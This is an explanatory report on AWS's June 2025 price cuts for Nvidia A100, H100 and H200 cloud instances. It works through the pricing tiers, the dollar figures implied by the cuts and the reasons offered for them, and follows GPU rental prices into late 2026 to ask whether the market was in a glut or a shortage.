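# The June 2025 AWS price cuts on Nvidia A100, H100 and H200 instances

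## What AWS changed in June 2025

In June 2025 Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud-computing business, cut its rental prices for servers built around Nvidia's A100, H100 and H200 chips by up to 45%. These chips are graphics processing units (GPUs), which companies use to train and run AI models. Some observers thought AWS was passing on lower costs and responding to competitors. Others saw the cuts as a sign that the industry had bought too many GPUs and that the chips were losing value faster than their owners had assumed in their accounts.

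Renting GPUs is common because buying them is expensive. IntuitionLabs' *H100 Rental Prices Compared* (2025) puts the purchase price of an H100 at $25,000 to $40,000, before power and housing. Cloud companies charge by the hour, but their servers hold different numbers of GPUs, so prices are usually compared per GPU-hour, meaning one GPU rented for one hour.

AWS rents out GPUs through its EC2 service as part of "instances", which are virtual servers of fixed sizes. The cut covered four instance types, and the main size of each has eight GPUs. P4d and P4de instances use A100s, from Nvidia's Ampere generation, and P4de has the version with more memory. P5 instances use H100s, from the next generation, Hopper. P5en instances use H200s, which are also Hopper chips but have 1.7 times the memory of an H100. These were no longer the newest GPUs on AWS, which had begun renting out the B200, from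 the Blackwell generation that followed Hopper, on May 15, 2025.

### Four ways to pay

The on-demand price is the published hourly rate. The customer commits to nothing and can stop at any time.

A Savings Plan gives customers a lower rate in return for committing to spend a fixed dollar amount per hour for one or three years. According to AWS's *Savings Plans FAQs*, AWS bills usage at the plan's rates up to the committed amount and at on-demand rates beyond it. An EC2 Instance Savings Plan ties the customer to one instance family in one region, such as P5 in Northern Virginia. A Compute Savings Plan lets the customer move between families and regions but usually costs more, and neither plan reserves any machines.

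Capacity Blocks reserve GPUs for a set future period. The customer pays upfront, at a rate that AWS revises periodically based on supply and demand. AWS's *Amazon EC2 Capacity Blocks for ML pricing* gives the example of a customer who books four P5 instances on March 20, 2025, for 48 hours at the end of that month. The 192 instance-hours cost $31.464 each, or $6,041 in total, paid in advance. The customer shuts the instances down an hour early and gets none of the reservation fee back.

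Last, AWS sells spare capacity at a floating "spot" price and can take the machines back at short notice. Spot prices vary widely even within one region. According to Holori's *AWS p5.48xlarge Price*, on April 20, 2026 a P5 instance in Northern Virginia cost $15.64 an hour in the cheapest group of data centres and $55.04, the full on-demand price, in two others.

The cuts AWS announced in June applied only to on-demand and Savings Plan prices. They excluded Capacity Blocks, as ITPro's *AWS just quietly increased EC2 Capacity Block prices* points out, although AWS lowered those rates separately twice in 2025.

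### The reductions

AWS announced the price cuts on June 5 in *Announcing up to 45% price reduction for Amazon EC2 NVIDIA GPU-accelerated instances* (2025). The lower on-demand prices took effect on June 1, and the lower Savings Plan prices applied to plans bought after June 4. AWS calculated the percentage reductions from its May 31 prices.

| Way of paying | P4d and P4de (A100) | P5 (H100) | P5en (H200) |
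|---|---|---|---|
| On-demand | 33% | 44% | 25% |
| EC2 Instance plan, 1 year | 31% | – | – |
| EC2 Instance plan, 3 years | 25% | 45% | 26% |
| Compute plan, 1 year | 31% | 44% | 25% |
| Compute plan, 3 years | – | 25% | – |

The dashes mark cells that AWS left blank. Text copies of its table drop these blanks, so the remaining figures can shift under the wrong plan. The placement here matches GIXtools' *AWS cuts prices of some EC2 Nvidia GPU-accelerated instances*, a repost of a Network World report, and Krishnakumar's *AWS Announces Significant Price Reductions for NVIDIA GPU EC2 Instances*. Pump's *AWS EC2 Pricing Update 2025* merges the two kinds of plan into one, so a reader would conclude that the price of every three-year P5 plan fell by 45%, when the Compute version fell by only 25%.

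The best check on the P5 and P5en figures is AWS's *One Year EC2 Instance Savings Plans are now available* (2025), a June 17 notice that introduced that plan for both types. The plan did not exist on June 5, so there was no price to cut. This settles every figure in the P5 column. The blanks in the bottom row, for the A100 instances and P5en, rest on the two press readings alone. A blank there could mean either that AWS offered no such plan or that it left the price unchanged.

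The percentages apply to servers running Amazon Linux, AWS's own free operating system. AWS said in *Pricing and usage model updates for Amazon EC2 instances* (2025) that the cuts were slightly smaller for other operating systems, presumably because their licence fees did not fall.

The table doesn't include the P5e, which also has eight H200s. AWS launched it through Capacity Blocks, according to AWS's *Amazon EC2 P5e instances are generally available via EC2 Capacity Blocks* (2024). If AWS was still selling it only that way in June 2025, the P5e had no on-demand price to cut.

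### The price of an H100 before and after

AWS announced the cuts as percentages, without dollar amounts, which has caused a good deal of confusion. Most commentary is about the P5 instance.

After the cut, an eight-GPU P5 cost $55.04 an hour on demand in AWS's main US regions. A 44% reduction implies an earlier price of $55.04 ÷ 0.56, or a little over $98, and listings from before the cut are consistent with this. The text of Vantage's *p5.48xlarge* page, which seems not to have been updated, still lists $98.32 an hour. CloudPrice's *p5.48xlarge*, with data from July 2024, lists $71,773.60 a month, which is also $98.32 an hour for a 730-hour month. The price per H100 therefore fell from $12.29 an hour to $6.88.

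IntuitionLabs also quotes a much lower figure for the old P5 price, $60.54, from a snapshot by Thunder Compute, a GPU cloud company. Taking 44% off that would leave about $34, which is far from AWS's list price, as IntuitionLabs notes.

The on-demand price has not changed since the cut. *AquiLLM* (Boscoe, Saikrishnan and colleagues, 2026), a paper on a research tool for astronomers, lists $55.04 as of September 2026. IntuitionLabs found the same price on October 10, and $68.80 in Northern California, where AWS charges a quarter more. A November paper, *Multi-Objective Scheduling of LLM-Based Multi-Agent Workflows in Cloud Computing* (2026), also lists $55.04, along with $63.30 for the P5en. The P5en price works out to $7.91 per H200-hour and, after a 25% cut, implies an earlier price of about $84 per instance.

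A flat list price is weak evidence about the market, though. An AWS spokesperson told ITPro that the company has committed not to raise on-demand and Savings Plan prices. Under that commitment, those prices can only fall or stay flat, even if rental prices rise elsewhere. AWS did raise its Capacity Blocks rates in 2026.

Customers on Savings Plans pay considerably less than $6.88. The table below shows Holori's April 2026 prices for a P5 in Northern Virginia, with nothing paid upfront, and the pre-cut prices calculated from them. The last column is an estimate because it assumes that AWS did not change the plan rates between June 2025 and April 2026.

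| Way of paying | Per instance-hour | Per GPU-hour | Cut in June 2025 | Implied earlier price per instance-hour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| On-demand | $55.04 | $6.88 | 44% | $98 |
| Compute plan, 1 year | $43.34 | $5.42 | 44% | $77 |
| Compute plan, 3 years | $40.42 | $5.05 | 25% | $54 |
| EC2 Instance plan, 1 year | $34.68 | $4.33 | not yet on sale | – |
| EC2 Instance plan, 3 years | $23.78 | $2.97 | 45% | $43 |

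The exception is the three-year Compute plan, a long but flexible commitment. On these numbers, its discount from the on-demand price fell from about 45% to 27%, as AWS made short rentals much cheaper. The three-year plan that ties a customer to P5 kept its full discount.

### Where the $3.90 figure comes from

Several price trackers have mistakenly reported about $3.90 per H100-hour as AWS's on-demand price after the cut. An earlier edition of IntuitionLabs' *H100 Rental Prices* (2025) gave that number, and Alpha One Index's *Cloud GPU Pricing Index* gave $3.93 in February 2026.

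The $3.93 figure matches a Capacity Blocks rate in AWS's worked example from March 2025, where the P5 rate of $31.464 divided by eight GPUs is $3.933. The figure therefore belongs to a different product and predates the June cut. The $3.90 figure is probably the same number rounded, but IntuitionLabs took it from a web-hosting company's article, and it could not be traced further. IntuitionLabs states in its October 2026 update that $3.90 does not match AWS's list price.

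Krishnakumar gives a similar figure, $3.8592, as the hourly price of a whole P5 instance before the cut, and subtracts 44% to reach $2.16. But $3.8592 is exactly the hourly fee AWS charges for running one edition of Red Hat Enterprise Linux, a commercial operating system, on such a server, and that fee does not include the GPUs.

The mix-up matters for anyone using the cut as evidence about GPU rents, because a fall from $12.29 to $3.90 would be 68%, while AWS's on-demand price fell by 44%. In March 2025, customers who could book ahead and prepay were already paying less than a third of the old on-demand price. The new on-demand price of $55.04 was still 75% above that March rate, so the June announcement changed very little for these customers.

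### What came with the cut

Along with the price cuts, AWS began offering what it called at-scale on-demand capacity in regions that had lacked it: P4d in Seoul, Sydney, London and central Canada; P4de in Northern Virginia; P5 in Mumbai, Tokyo, Jakarta and São Paulo; and P5en in Mumbai, Tokyo and Jakarta. It also began selling Savings Plans for its B200 instances, which had launched three weeks earlier and which customers could previously get only through Capacity Blocks.

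A week later AWS extended the reductions to SageMaker AI, a service in which it manages the servers so that customers can focus on building models. AWS's *Announcing price reductions for Amazon SageMaker AI GPU-accelerated instances* (2025), dated June 12, again announced cuts of up to 45%, this time including the P5e. The on-demand cuts took effect on June 9, and the Savings Plan cuts applied to purchases after June 16. Outside the United States, AWS also lowered the price of SageMaker training plans for its three Hopper instance types and for trn1, which runs on AWS's own Trainium chips.

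The staggered dates caused some confusion. A customer asked on AWS's help forum, in *SageMaker AI Savings Plans calculator issue with P5 instance pricing*, why the pricing page showed negative savings. The page listed the new on-demand price next to the old Savings Plan price, which was higher.

### Customers who already had a Savings Plan

AWS applied the lower plan rates to purchases made after June 4 and did not mention existing plans. Last Week in AWS, a newsletter about the company's services, shared a reader's inference that existing customers would keep paying the old rate until their terms ended. The newsletter acknowledged that this interpretation might be wrong and complained about the expensive ambiguity in AWS's wording.

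A customer who bought a one-year Compute plan in May 2025 to cover one P5 instance paid roughly $77 an hour, about a fifth less than the on-demand price. From June 1, anyone could rent the same server for $55.04 an hour with no commitment. If the old rate stood, the plan now cost some $22 an hour more than having no plan, or about $16,000 over a month of continuous use. The customer could still spend the commitment on other kinds of server. Someone with a three-year EC2 Instance plan for P5 did not have that option, and was paying around $43 an hour for what a new buyer could apparently get for under $24.

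Customers who already had Savings Plans probably got no reduction on the usage their plans covered, and paid the lower on-demand price only on usage beyond that. Customers cannot modify or cancel a Savings Plan, according to AWS's *What do I need to know about Savings Plans*. The FAQs allow returns, but only within seven days of purchase, in the same calendar month, and for commitments of $100 an hour or less. A customer who bought a small plan on June 2 could therefore have returned it and bought again at the lower rate, but one who bought on May 30 could not. When AWS lowered plan prices on another occasion, it offered the new prices to people buying new plans, according to *EC2 Price Reduction*. None of these documents states outright that existing customers kept their old rates, and the FAQs do not address price cuts in the middle of a term.

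## Why AWS cut its prices

AWS said it cut prices because its costs fall as it grows and it passes the savings on to customers. Owen Rogers, who directs cloud research at the Uptime Institute, a data centre standards body, describes how this could work for GPUs in *Cloud AI price cuts challenge dedicated deployments* (2025). As demand rises, AWS buys more servers, gets a lower price per server from suppliers such as Nvidia because its orders are larger, and then lowers its own prices.

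AWS often cuts prices. It counted its cut to the price of running Microsoft's SQL Server on EC2 as its 62nd, and it attributed another cut to work with suppliers and more efficient hardware and software.

AWS opened its June announcement by saying that GPUs were scarce because demand had outgrown supply across the industry, and that this was making them more expensive to secure. AWS's own costs could still have fallen if it bought on better terms than everyone else. But a company whose costs fall while its product is scarce can leave its price unchanged and keep the difference as profit, so lower costs alone don't explain why AWS cut its prices.

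### Unsold hours

GPU clouds usually leave their on-demand prices unchanged for long periods while utilisation (the share of available hours that customers are using) rises and falls, according to SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage* (2026). SemiAnalysis is a research firm that tracks GPU rents and arranges a few rentals itself. Providers cut prices to attract customers if utilisation is too low, and raise them if the servers are full. Most GPU rental by value takes place under private contracts, and posted prices often change only after contract prices have.

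The P5's list price dropped sharply once, then stayed the same for at least 17 months. A single cut like that can reflect market changes that built up over a long period, so the 44% cut doesn't mean that costs or rental prices fell by 44% in the spring of 2025.

If AWS follows the same rule, it cut prices because too many on-demand hours were going unsold. AWS published no utilisation figures with the cuts, but it also added on-demand capacity in nine regions, and a company short of GPUs would have little reason to offer more of them without a commitment from customers. Four of the regions got P4d servers, whose A100s were by then two generations old, so AWS was probably reusing machines it already owned.

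AWS could have had unsold hours even if GPUs were scarce. Before the cut, an H100-hour cost about three times as much on demand as through Capacity Blocks, so demand could easily have been strong at the Capacity Blocks price but weak at the on-demand price.

Rogers also thinks Amazon had become better at keeping its GPUs busy. He cites Greenland, a project that lets teams draw on a shared pool of GPUs. Better scheduling leaves more GPU hours to sell, which would also be consistent with the added capacity, but Rogers does not say how many hours it freed.

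He also suggests that AWS could accept a thinner margin on each hour because it was selling so many more hours. After the 44% cut, AWS had to sell about 1.8 times as many on-demand P5 hours (1 ÷ 0.56) to bring in the same revenue. With a fixed number of servers, this was possible only if customers had been using no more than 56% of the available hours. Otherwise AWS either needed more servers or accepted lower revenue from on-demand P5s.

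### Why the H100 price fell most

Rogers argues that AWS's new B200 instances drew demand away from its older chips, and that AWS discounted the older ones to win some of it back. AWS had similarly cut the price of its older P3 instances when it launched the P3dn, a GPU instance with faster networking.

AWS gave the H100 the largest discount, followed by the A100 and then the H200, the newest of the three. Age alone does not explain this order, because the A100 is the oldest and would have had the largest discount.

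AWS's old prices better explain the H100's discount. Before June, AWS charged $12.29 per H100-hour but only about $10.55 per H200-hour, although the H200 is the better chip. The cuts made the H200 more expensive than the H100 again. The H100's 44% cut equals the H200's 25% cut followed by another 25% off the remaining price. AWS had probably set the H100 price when rental prices were higher and left it unchanged. If so, about half of the H100 cut corrected a price that had become too high relative to AWS's H200 price.

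Savings from scale alone do not easily explain why AWS cut prices so much more on H100 instances than on H200 instances, since there is no obvious reason for its costs to have fallen so much more on H100 servers.

### Competition with Azure and Google Cloud

Kaustubh K, a practice director at the research firm Everest Group, told Network World that the cuts were "a targeted price competition move". He said the instances were already in demand. He thought AWS wanted to compete more aggressively with Microsoft Azure and Google Cloud and win the long-term loyalty of companies' AI teams.

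The Savings Plan prices partly fit the point about loyalty, since AWS cut the price of the three-year plan that ties customers to P5 by much more than the price of the flexible plan. But on-demand customers, who can leave at any time, got almost as large a cut as customers on the P5 plan.

*Spotlight* (2026), a paper on cheaper ways to train image models, lists on-demand prices for a server with eight H100s on June 9, 2026. AWS charged $55.04 an hour, Google $88.49 and Azure $98.32. Azure's price is exactly the same as AWS's old price, so the two companies were probably charging the same before June 2025. If so, the cut put AWS 44% below Azure rather than helping it catch up with a cheaper rival.

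Azure also rents out single H100s, for $6.98 an hour in September 2026 according to Boscoe and colleagues. If Azure already charged that in June 2025, AWS's new hourly price of $6.88 per GPU was ten cents lower, which would support Kaustubh's reading. Boscoe and colleagues say AWS has no single-H100 instance, but *Multi-Objective Scheduling of LLM-Based Multi-Agent Workflows in Cloud Computing* lists one, the p5.4xlarge, at the same $6.88.

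Rogers expected Google and Microsoft to cut their prices in response, because no provider wants to look expensive. They had made similar cuts before. Fortune's *cloud price cuts continue* (2016) reported that in January 2016, about a week after AWS cut prices by up to 5%, Microsoft responded with cuts of up to 17% on some of its own servers. Brian Hillger (2017), announcing lower prices on Microsoft's Azure blog, wrote of a "longstanding commitment to match AWS on price drops".

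This time neither company had matched AWS a year later, at least in the list price of an eight-H100 server. Wu, Liu and colleagues, in *RLBoost* (2025), averaged prices across regions four months after the cut and got $101.62 for Google and $65.96 for AWS. *Spotlight* gives lower figures for both, $88.49 for Google and $55.04 for AWS. AWS had not changed its price, so the difference probably comes from the choice of regions rather than a price cut by Google. In both papers Google charges between 50% and 65% more than AWS.

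Google and Microsoft may have responded in less visible ways, such as private discounts. Google Cloud's *Dynamic Workload Scheduler pricing* lists A100s at $2.00 to $2.40 per GPU-hour for customers who can wait for capacity, but the page gives no start date, so these rates may be unrelated to AWS's cuts. *Spotlight* lists Azure's spot price as $18.17 for the whole server, less than a fifth of its list price. Microsoft and Google may also have had fewer unsold hours than AWS. Under the pricing rule SemiAnalysis describes, a provider with full servers has no reason to match a rival's cut.

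### Competition with neoclouds

Rogers also thinks that cheaper "neoclouds", companies that mainly rent out GPUs, forced AWS to cut its prices. If so, the price gap between AWS and the neoclouds should have shrunk afterwards, and it did. The remaining gap varied by neocloud.

Thunder Compute's *On-demand GPUs* lists CoreWeave, one of the largest neoclouds, at $6.16 per H100-hour and Lambda at $3.29. These two figures are less reliable than the others because the table is undated and Thunder Compute competes with the companies in it. TMTPost's *GPU租赁最高涨21%，云计算服务提供商Nebius盘前涨超9%*, a Chinese news item from September 2026, gives the prices of Nebius, another large neocloud.

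| Provider | On-demand price per H100-hour | Date | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Azure, eight-GPU server | $12.29 | June 2026 | *Spotlight* |
| Google Cloud, eight-GPU server | $11.06 | June 2026 | *Spotlight* |
| Azure, single GPU | $6.98 | September 2026 | Boscoe and colleagues |
| AWS | $6.88 | September 2026 | Boscoe and colleagues |
| CoreWeave | $6.16 | undated | Thunder Compute |
| Nebius | $3.85, then $4.50 from October 1 | September 2026 | TMTPost |
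| Lambda | $3.29 | undated | Thunder Compute |
| RunPod | $1.99–3.49 | September 2026 | Boscoe and colleagues |

On these figures, AWS charges about 12% more than CoreWeave. At its old price, it would have charged twice as much as CoreWeave. The neocloud explanation therefore fits well if AWS was responding to CoreWeave, but it fits poorly for the cheaper companies, since AWS still charged between two and three and a half times as much as RunPod in September 2026. EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026) reports a median of $3.53 across 36 advertised rates in mid-October, which was also far below AWS's price.

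Better equipment could explain some of the remaining gap. *RLBoost* notes that a full P5 server has a 3,200-gigabit network connection, which matters to customers who train a model across many servers. But the single-H100 p5.4xlarge has only a 100-gigabit connection and costs just as much per GPU, so networking can't explain the whole gap. AWS may be able to charge more because many customers already keep their data and software on AWS.

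The gap has since narrowed further because neoclouds raised their prices. Nebius's October increase cut AWS's premium over Nebius from 79% to 53% and was its second in three months, according to KSL's *Nebius hikes AI cloud prices again as demand for computing power soars*. In August 2025, Rogers had thought such increases were unlikely because a provider that raised prices would lose customers' trust.

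### Renting against owning

The cuts also made renting a server more competitive with buying one. An owner pays for the server even when it is idle, while a cloud customer can pay only for the hours used, so owning is cheaper only above some level of utilisation. Rogers put that threshold at 33% before the cuts and 38% after them.

His analysis dates the cuts to July, but AWS's notices are from June 5 and June 12, and the 44% he cites matches the June cut to P5. He also writes that the average price of an H100 instance across large clouds and neoclouds fell from $66 to $59 "per month". That is far too low for a month's rental of an H100 server, but the figures make sense as hourly prices for eight GPUs. The P5 price fell by $43.28 an hour, which would lower a simple average of six or seven providers by about $7.

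Hourly prices give roughly the same threshold. If owning breaks even with renting at 33% utilisation when the rental price is $66 an hour, owning costs 0.33 × $66, or about $22, for every hour of the day. At a rental price of $59, the break-even point is $22 ÷ $59, or about 37%. Rounding in the published figures could explain the difference from Rogers' 38%.

His example is a company that bought a server expecting to use it 35% of the time, or about 256 hours in a 730-hour month. Owning the server costs roughly $15,900 a month, however much it is used. Renting one for those hours would have cost about $16,900 at the old average price and $15,100 at the new one, so buying went from saving the company about $1,000 a month to losing it about $800.

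Prices at individual providers differ widely from the average, though. If a company would only rent from AWS on demand, the same $22 gives a threshold of 22% before the cut and 40% after it. If it would use a neocloud at $3 per GPU-hour, owning pays off only above about 90%, and AWS's cut didn't change that.

The $22 figure also helps test AWS's claim that it was passing on savings. Rogers says large clouds have lower costs than most companies can achieve, so AWS probably pays less than $22 an hour to own and run such a server. Even at $22, if AWS was selling more than about half of its P5 hours, its full cost per hour sold was less than the $43 it cut from the hourly price. In that case, savings could have paid for only part of the cut, and the rest came out of AWS's margin.

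## Whether the cut was a sign of a GPU glut

In a glut, owners have more GPUs than they can rent out at prices that cover their costs. AWS's price cut alone doesn't show a glut, because its old H100 price was far above what most renters paid. Rental prices elsewhere, before and after June 2025, are better evidence.

### The case for a glut in 2025

H100 rents had been falling for more than a year when AWS cut its prices. The H100 index published by Silicon Data, a company that tracks GPU rents, fell 23%, from $3.06 per GPU-hour in September 2024 to $2.36 in June 2025.

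Crosley (2025), in *GPU Cloud Prices Collapse*, used the AWS cut as evidence. He writes for Introl, a company that installs GPU servers. He argued that supply had caught up with the orders placed during the earlier shortage, that more than 300 new providers had entered the H100 market in 2025, and that AI startups were training fewer large models from scratch. In his view, the cut brought AWS into line with the market.

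But some of his figures are wrong. He lists AWS's on-demand price in December 2025 as $3.50 per H100-hour, about half the real price of $6.88, so AWS was much further from the market price than he thought. He also says rents fell 64% from a peak of $8 an hour in late 2024, but on-demand H100s cost about $3 an hour then, according to SemiAnalysis.

Laurent Gil, president of Cast AI, which sells software for managing cloud costs, thought cloud companies might have more inventory than they needed. He based this on spot prices rather than the June cut. In one region, the spot price of a P5 instance fell 88% between January 2024 and September 2025, from $105.20 an hour to $12.16, or $1.52 per GPU. Such a low spot price suggests that AWS still had idle H100s three months after the cut. But 88% was the most extreme case, and the starting price was higher than AWS's usual on-demand price at the time.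 Gil was also talking only about older chips, and said the newest Blackwell processors were still extremely scarce.

Some H100 owners may have been losing money. Crosley repeats an estimate from the news site Cybernews that an H100 must earn $1.65 an hour for its owner to recover the investment. In October 2025, one-year contracts typically cost between $1.45 and $1.95 an hour.

SemiAnalysis, which later argued that GPUs were very scarce, agrees that supply was looser before late 2025. Operators had much more inventory, and neoclouds competed on price to keep their machines in use before newer chips arrived. So the H100 market had slack when AWS cut its prices, and people who saw the cut as a sign of that were probably right.

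### Rents after the cut

People who expected the slack to last were wrong. Rents kept falling for about four months and then rose sharply.

SemiAnalysis surveys more than 100 buyers and sellers every month and reports the range that covers the middle half of their prices. The midpoint of that range for a one-year H100 contract rose 38%, from $1.70 in October 2025 to $2.35 in March 2026. The table below comes from SemiAnalysis' *GPU Spot-Contract Composite Index methodology*, which also gives on-demand prices and a composite price across many kinds of rental.

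| Period | Composite | On-demand | One-year contract |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4th quarter 2024 | $3.91 | $2.85–3.15 | $1.90–2.10 |
| 2nd quarter 2025 | $3.34 | $2.50–3.00 | $1.80–2.10 |
| July 2025 | $2.79 | $2.25–3.00 | $1.70–2.00 |
| October 2025 | $2.84 | $2.20–3.00 | $1.45–1.95 |
| January 2026 | $2.82 | $2.20–3.00 | $1.50–2.05 |
| March 2026 | $2.80 | sold out | $2.00–2.70 |
| April 2026 | – | sold out | $2.10–2.70 |

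By March 2026, half the providers SemiAnalysis asked could not supply even 64 Hopper GPUs. Some customers were renewing H100 contracts at the rate they had agreed two or three years earlier. In September, *ClusterMAX 3.0*, a SemiAnalysis review of GPU clouds, said that "GPU supply has gone to zero" (Nanos, Harshe and Kruse, 2026).

SemiAnalysis sells rental data and arranges some rentals, so it has an interest in a busy market. But Silicon Data's H100 index also rose, reaching $3.08 in late November 2026, 31% above its June 2025 level and slightly above its September 2024 level.

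SemiAnalysis attributes the increase mainly to growing demand, especially from AI agents that write code, and to tighter supply. The annualised revenue of Anthropic, which makes the coding tool Claude Code, rose from $9 billion to more than $25 billion in about a quarter. On the supply side, memory prices jumped in January 2026, server makers raised prices by more than their costs had risen, and some operators delayed or abandoned new data centres.

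Neither was easy to foresee in mid-2025. Most people expected H100 rental prices to keep falling as the more efficient Blackwell chips arrived, and Crosley reported forecasts of a further 10–20% drop in 2026.

### AWS raises its Capacity Blocks rates

Since AWS won't raise its on-demand prices, its Capacity Blocks rates are a better guide to whether GPUs became scarcer. AWS revises these rates every quarter, up or down. It lowered them once in 2024 and twice in 2025, then raised them twice in 2026, by about 15% in January and about 20% in July.

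The P5e cost $34.61 an hour before January, or $4.33 per GPU. The January increase raised the per-GPU price to $4.98, and the July increase raised it to $5.97, a total rise of 38%.

Prices for the other instances did not all change in the same way. The table combines the January rates from ITPro with the July rates from Converge Digest's *AWS Raises EC2 Prices by About 20% for AI GPU Reservations* (2026). The earlier P5 rate comes from AWS's worked example of March 2025.

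| Instance | Earlier rate per GPU-hour | From January 2026 | From July 2026 | Total rise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| P5e (H200) | $4.33 | $4.98 | $5.97 | 38% |
| P5en (H200), US | $4.52 | $5.20 | $6.87 | 52% |
| P5en (H200), elsewhere | $4.52 | $5.20 | $6.24 | 38% |
| P5 (H100), US | $3.93 | probably $3.93 | $5.19 | 32% |
| P5 (H100), elsewhere | $3.93 | probably $3.93 | $4.72 | 20% |
| P4de (A100), US | – | – | $2.21 | – |
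| P6-B200 | – | – | $12.36 | – |
| P6-B300 | – | – | $14.04 | – |

InfoQ's *AWS Hikes EC2 Capacity Block Rates by 15%* includes the P5 in the January increase, along with the P4d and AWS's Trainium instances. The P5's rates make its inclusion doubtful. Its July rate outside the United States is exactly 20% above the March 2025 rate, so it could not have risen by 15% in between unless AWS had first cut it by a similar amount. Alpha One Index's figure of $3.93 in February 2026 also suggests that the rate had not changed. An engineer at the software company Snowflake, quoted by InfoQ, noticed that the January increase seemed to apply mainly to H200s.

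The H100 rate therefore probably rose only once, in July. In the United States, that increase was 32% for both the P5 and the P5en, well above the 20% in the headlines. This report has no earlier rates for the A100 and Blackwell instances to compare with.

These increases did not undo the June 2025 cut. After July, reserving an H100 through Capacity Blocks in the United States still cost 58% less than AWS's old on-demand price. But the premium for the new on-demand price over the Capacity Blocks rate fell from 75% to 33%. One AWS customer quoted by InfoQ complained that on-demand machines were rarely available, and that AWS was therefore advertising one price and in practice charging another.

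AWS said the January change reflected the supply and demand it expected that quarter. Corey Quinn, a consultant on cloud costs, disagreed, pointing out that AWS had raised the P5e rate to the same figure in every region, which he called a policy decision. But a company can set one price across regions in response to overall demand, so a uniform increase doesn't rule out scarcity.

Higher costs could also explain the July increase, which The Next Web's *AWS raises GPU prices 20% as the memory crunch bites* attributes largely to the shortage of memory chips. More expensive memory did not raise the cost of the many H100s and H200s that AWS had already bought. It does make new servers more expensive, which lets owners of old ones charge more, but only if customers want the GPUs. In a glut, AWS would have struggled to pass on higher costs.

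Rogers, writing for the Uptime Institute (2025), thought price increases were unlikely. He was right about AWS's on-demand prices, which stayed flat, but AWS raised its prices for reserved capacity, and neoclouds such as Nebius raised theirs too.

### Why the indexes disagree

Published H100 prices differ, partly because firms count different things. SemiAnalysis' composite averaged $3.34 in the second quarter of 2025, while Silicon Data's index stood at $2.36 in June.

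Advertised prices tend to be higher than the prices customers pay. When the median advertised rate was $3.53 per H100-hour in mid-October 2026, an index of completed rentals at neoclouds was $2.74, according to EconoTimes. Advertised prices also mean little when the provider has nothing left to rent.

The length of the contract matters at least as much. *Adding It Up* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026) compared data centre deals by annual revenue per megawatt of capacity. CoreWeave's contracts of three to six months brought in about $40 million, while five-year contracts at several companies brought in between $9.7 million and $18.7 million. A customer who commits for five years takes on the risk that rents will fall, and some of the five-year contracts may date from before rents rose. An index that mixes short and long contracts can therefore move because the mix has changed.

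The choice of providers also affects the measured price. SemiAnalysis' composite, which gives hyperscalers more weight than neoclouds, fell 16% between the second quarter of 2025 and July, while the midpoint for one-year contracts fell only 5%. AWS's own price cut may have caused part of the composite's drop, although SemiAnalysis says it favours sources whose prices move with the market over fixed list prices. If the cut did contribute, the drop is not independent evidence that the cut reflected a glut. The composite then stayed almost flat from October to March, while one-year contract prices rose 38%, so it did not show most of the shortage.

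Indexes of recent short-term deals can swing much further. Tunguz (2026) reported in *GPU Spot Prices Surge 114% in Six Weeks* that Ornn's index of completed rentals had the B200 at $2.31 an hour in early March 2026 and $4.95 six weeks later. Silicon Data's B200 index rose 24% in March, according to *SDH100RT SDB200RT Silicon Index*, an unofficial guide to the company's indexes. SemiAnalysis described customers competing to pay $14 an hour for B200 spot instances at AWS.

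The index firms have defended their approaches. In June 2026, Steve Hou, Silicon Data's head of research, said the company tracked tens of thousands of data points and "[did not] see any dramatic swings in GPU rental prices", only a modest rise and continuing scarcity. A few days earlier, Digital Today had relayed a report that H200 rents had fallen from about $7 to $4. SemiAnalysis argues that most indexes miss private contracts because they rely on posted or on-demand prices. Its own contract index depends on what survey participants choose to report.

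Because the indexes differ in so many ways, following one over time is safer than comparing price levels between them. In November 2026, Ornn's H200 price was more than twice Silicon Data's H100 price, although AWS charged only about 15% more for a reserved P5e (H200) than for a P5 (H100) in the United States.

### The forward curve that missed the rise

Silicon Data also publishes a forward curve, which SiliconANGLE (2026) describes as the industry's collective expectation of future on-demand prices. In November 2025, the curve put B200 rents at $3.91 an hour, but they reached $7.21, which is 84% higher.

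A forward curve can only reflect what people in the market know and expect at the time. The November curve came just after one-year H100 contracts had reached their low, before memory prices and demand for coding agents jumped. The miss shows how few people expected a shortage, not that Silicon Data built the curve badly. It is also a good reason not to treat today's curve as a reliable forecast.

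By April 2026 the curve showed that long contracts were not always cheaper than on-demand rentals. Some companies were willing to pay extra to be sure of getting GPUs later.

### Signs of slack in late 2026

In November 2026, talk of a glut returned. SemiAnalysis told clients it was starting to see "a broader pricing cooldown", weeks after its previous update had shown rental prices still rising.

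Its main example was SpaceX, Elon Musk's rocket company, which also rents out large numbers of GPUs. Parekh (2026), in the newsletter *AI*, reports that SpaceX cut the rent on small clusters of Blackwell chips from between $15 and $15.50 per GPU-hour to between $10 and $12, about what it already charged its largest customers. Small customers had been paying extra because GPUs were so hard to find, and that premium disappeared. The price for large customers apparently did not change, so rents overall fell less than the 20–35% cut suggests.

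Anthropic also reportedly decided not to renew its lease on about 50,000 H200s. SpaceX began offering them for early 2027 at around $5 per GPU-hour, 23% below Ornn's market price of $6.53. That is still more than the $4.33 AWS charged for a reserved H200 before January 2026.

Musk rejected the idea that his customers were leaving. 凤凰网's *马斯克再谈SpaceX算力对外租赁，嘲讽对手是“伪超大规模厂商”* (2026) reports him saying that Anthropic would very probably keep renting from SpaceX and wanted much more capacity, and that Google wanted more as well. Anthropic executives had told analysts earlier that month that the deal would not continue past mid-2027. Both sides have something to gain from their version, since Musk is selling capacity and Anthropic may be negotiating for it. Anthropic could also give up H200s because it wants newer chips, in which case its total demand might still be growing.

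The fall in Ornn's indexes reflects prices at more than one GPU provider. *SpaceX被曝下调Blackwell GPU租金最高约35% 并低价转租Anthropic退还的H200芯片* (SpaceX资讯, 2026), a repost of a report by the Chinese news agency Cailianshe, reports that the B200 had fallen 8.8% from its November peak to $9.07, the H200 16% to $6.53, and the B300 24% from its October peak to $10.87. Even so, Parekh puts B200 rents 48% above their late-August level. A few weeks of falling prices after such a steep climb could be the start of a glut or just the end of a spike.

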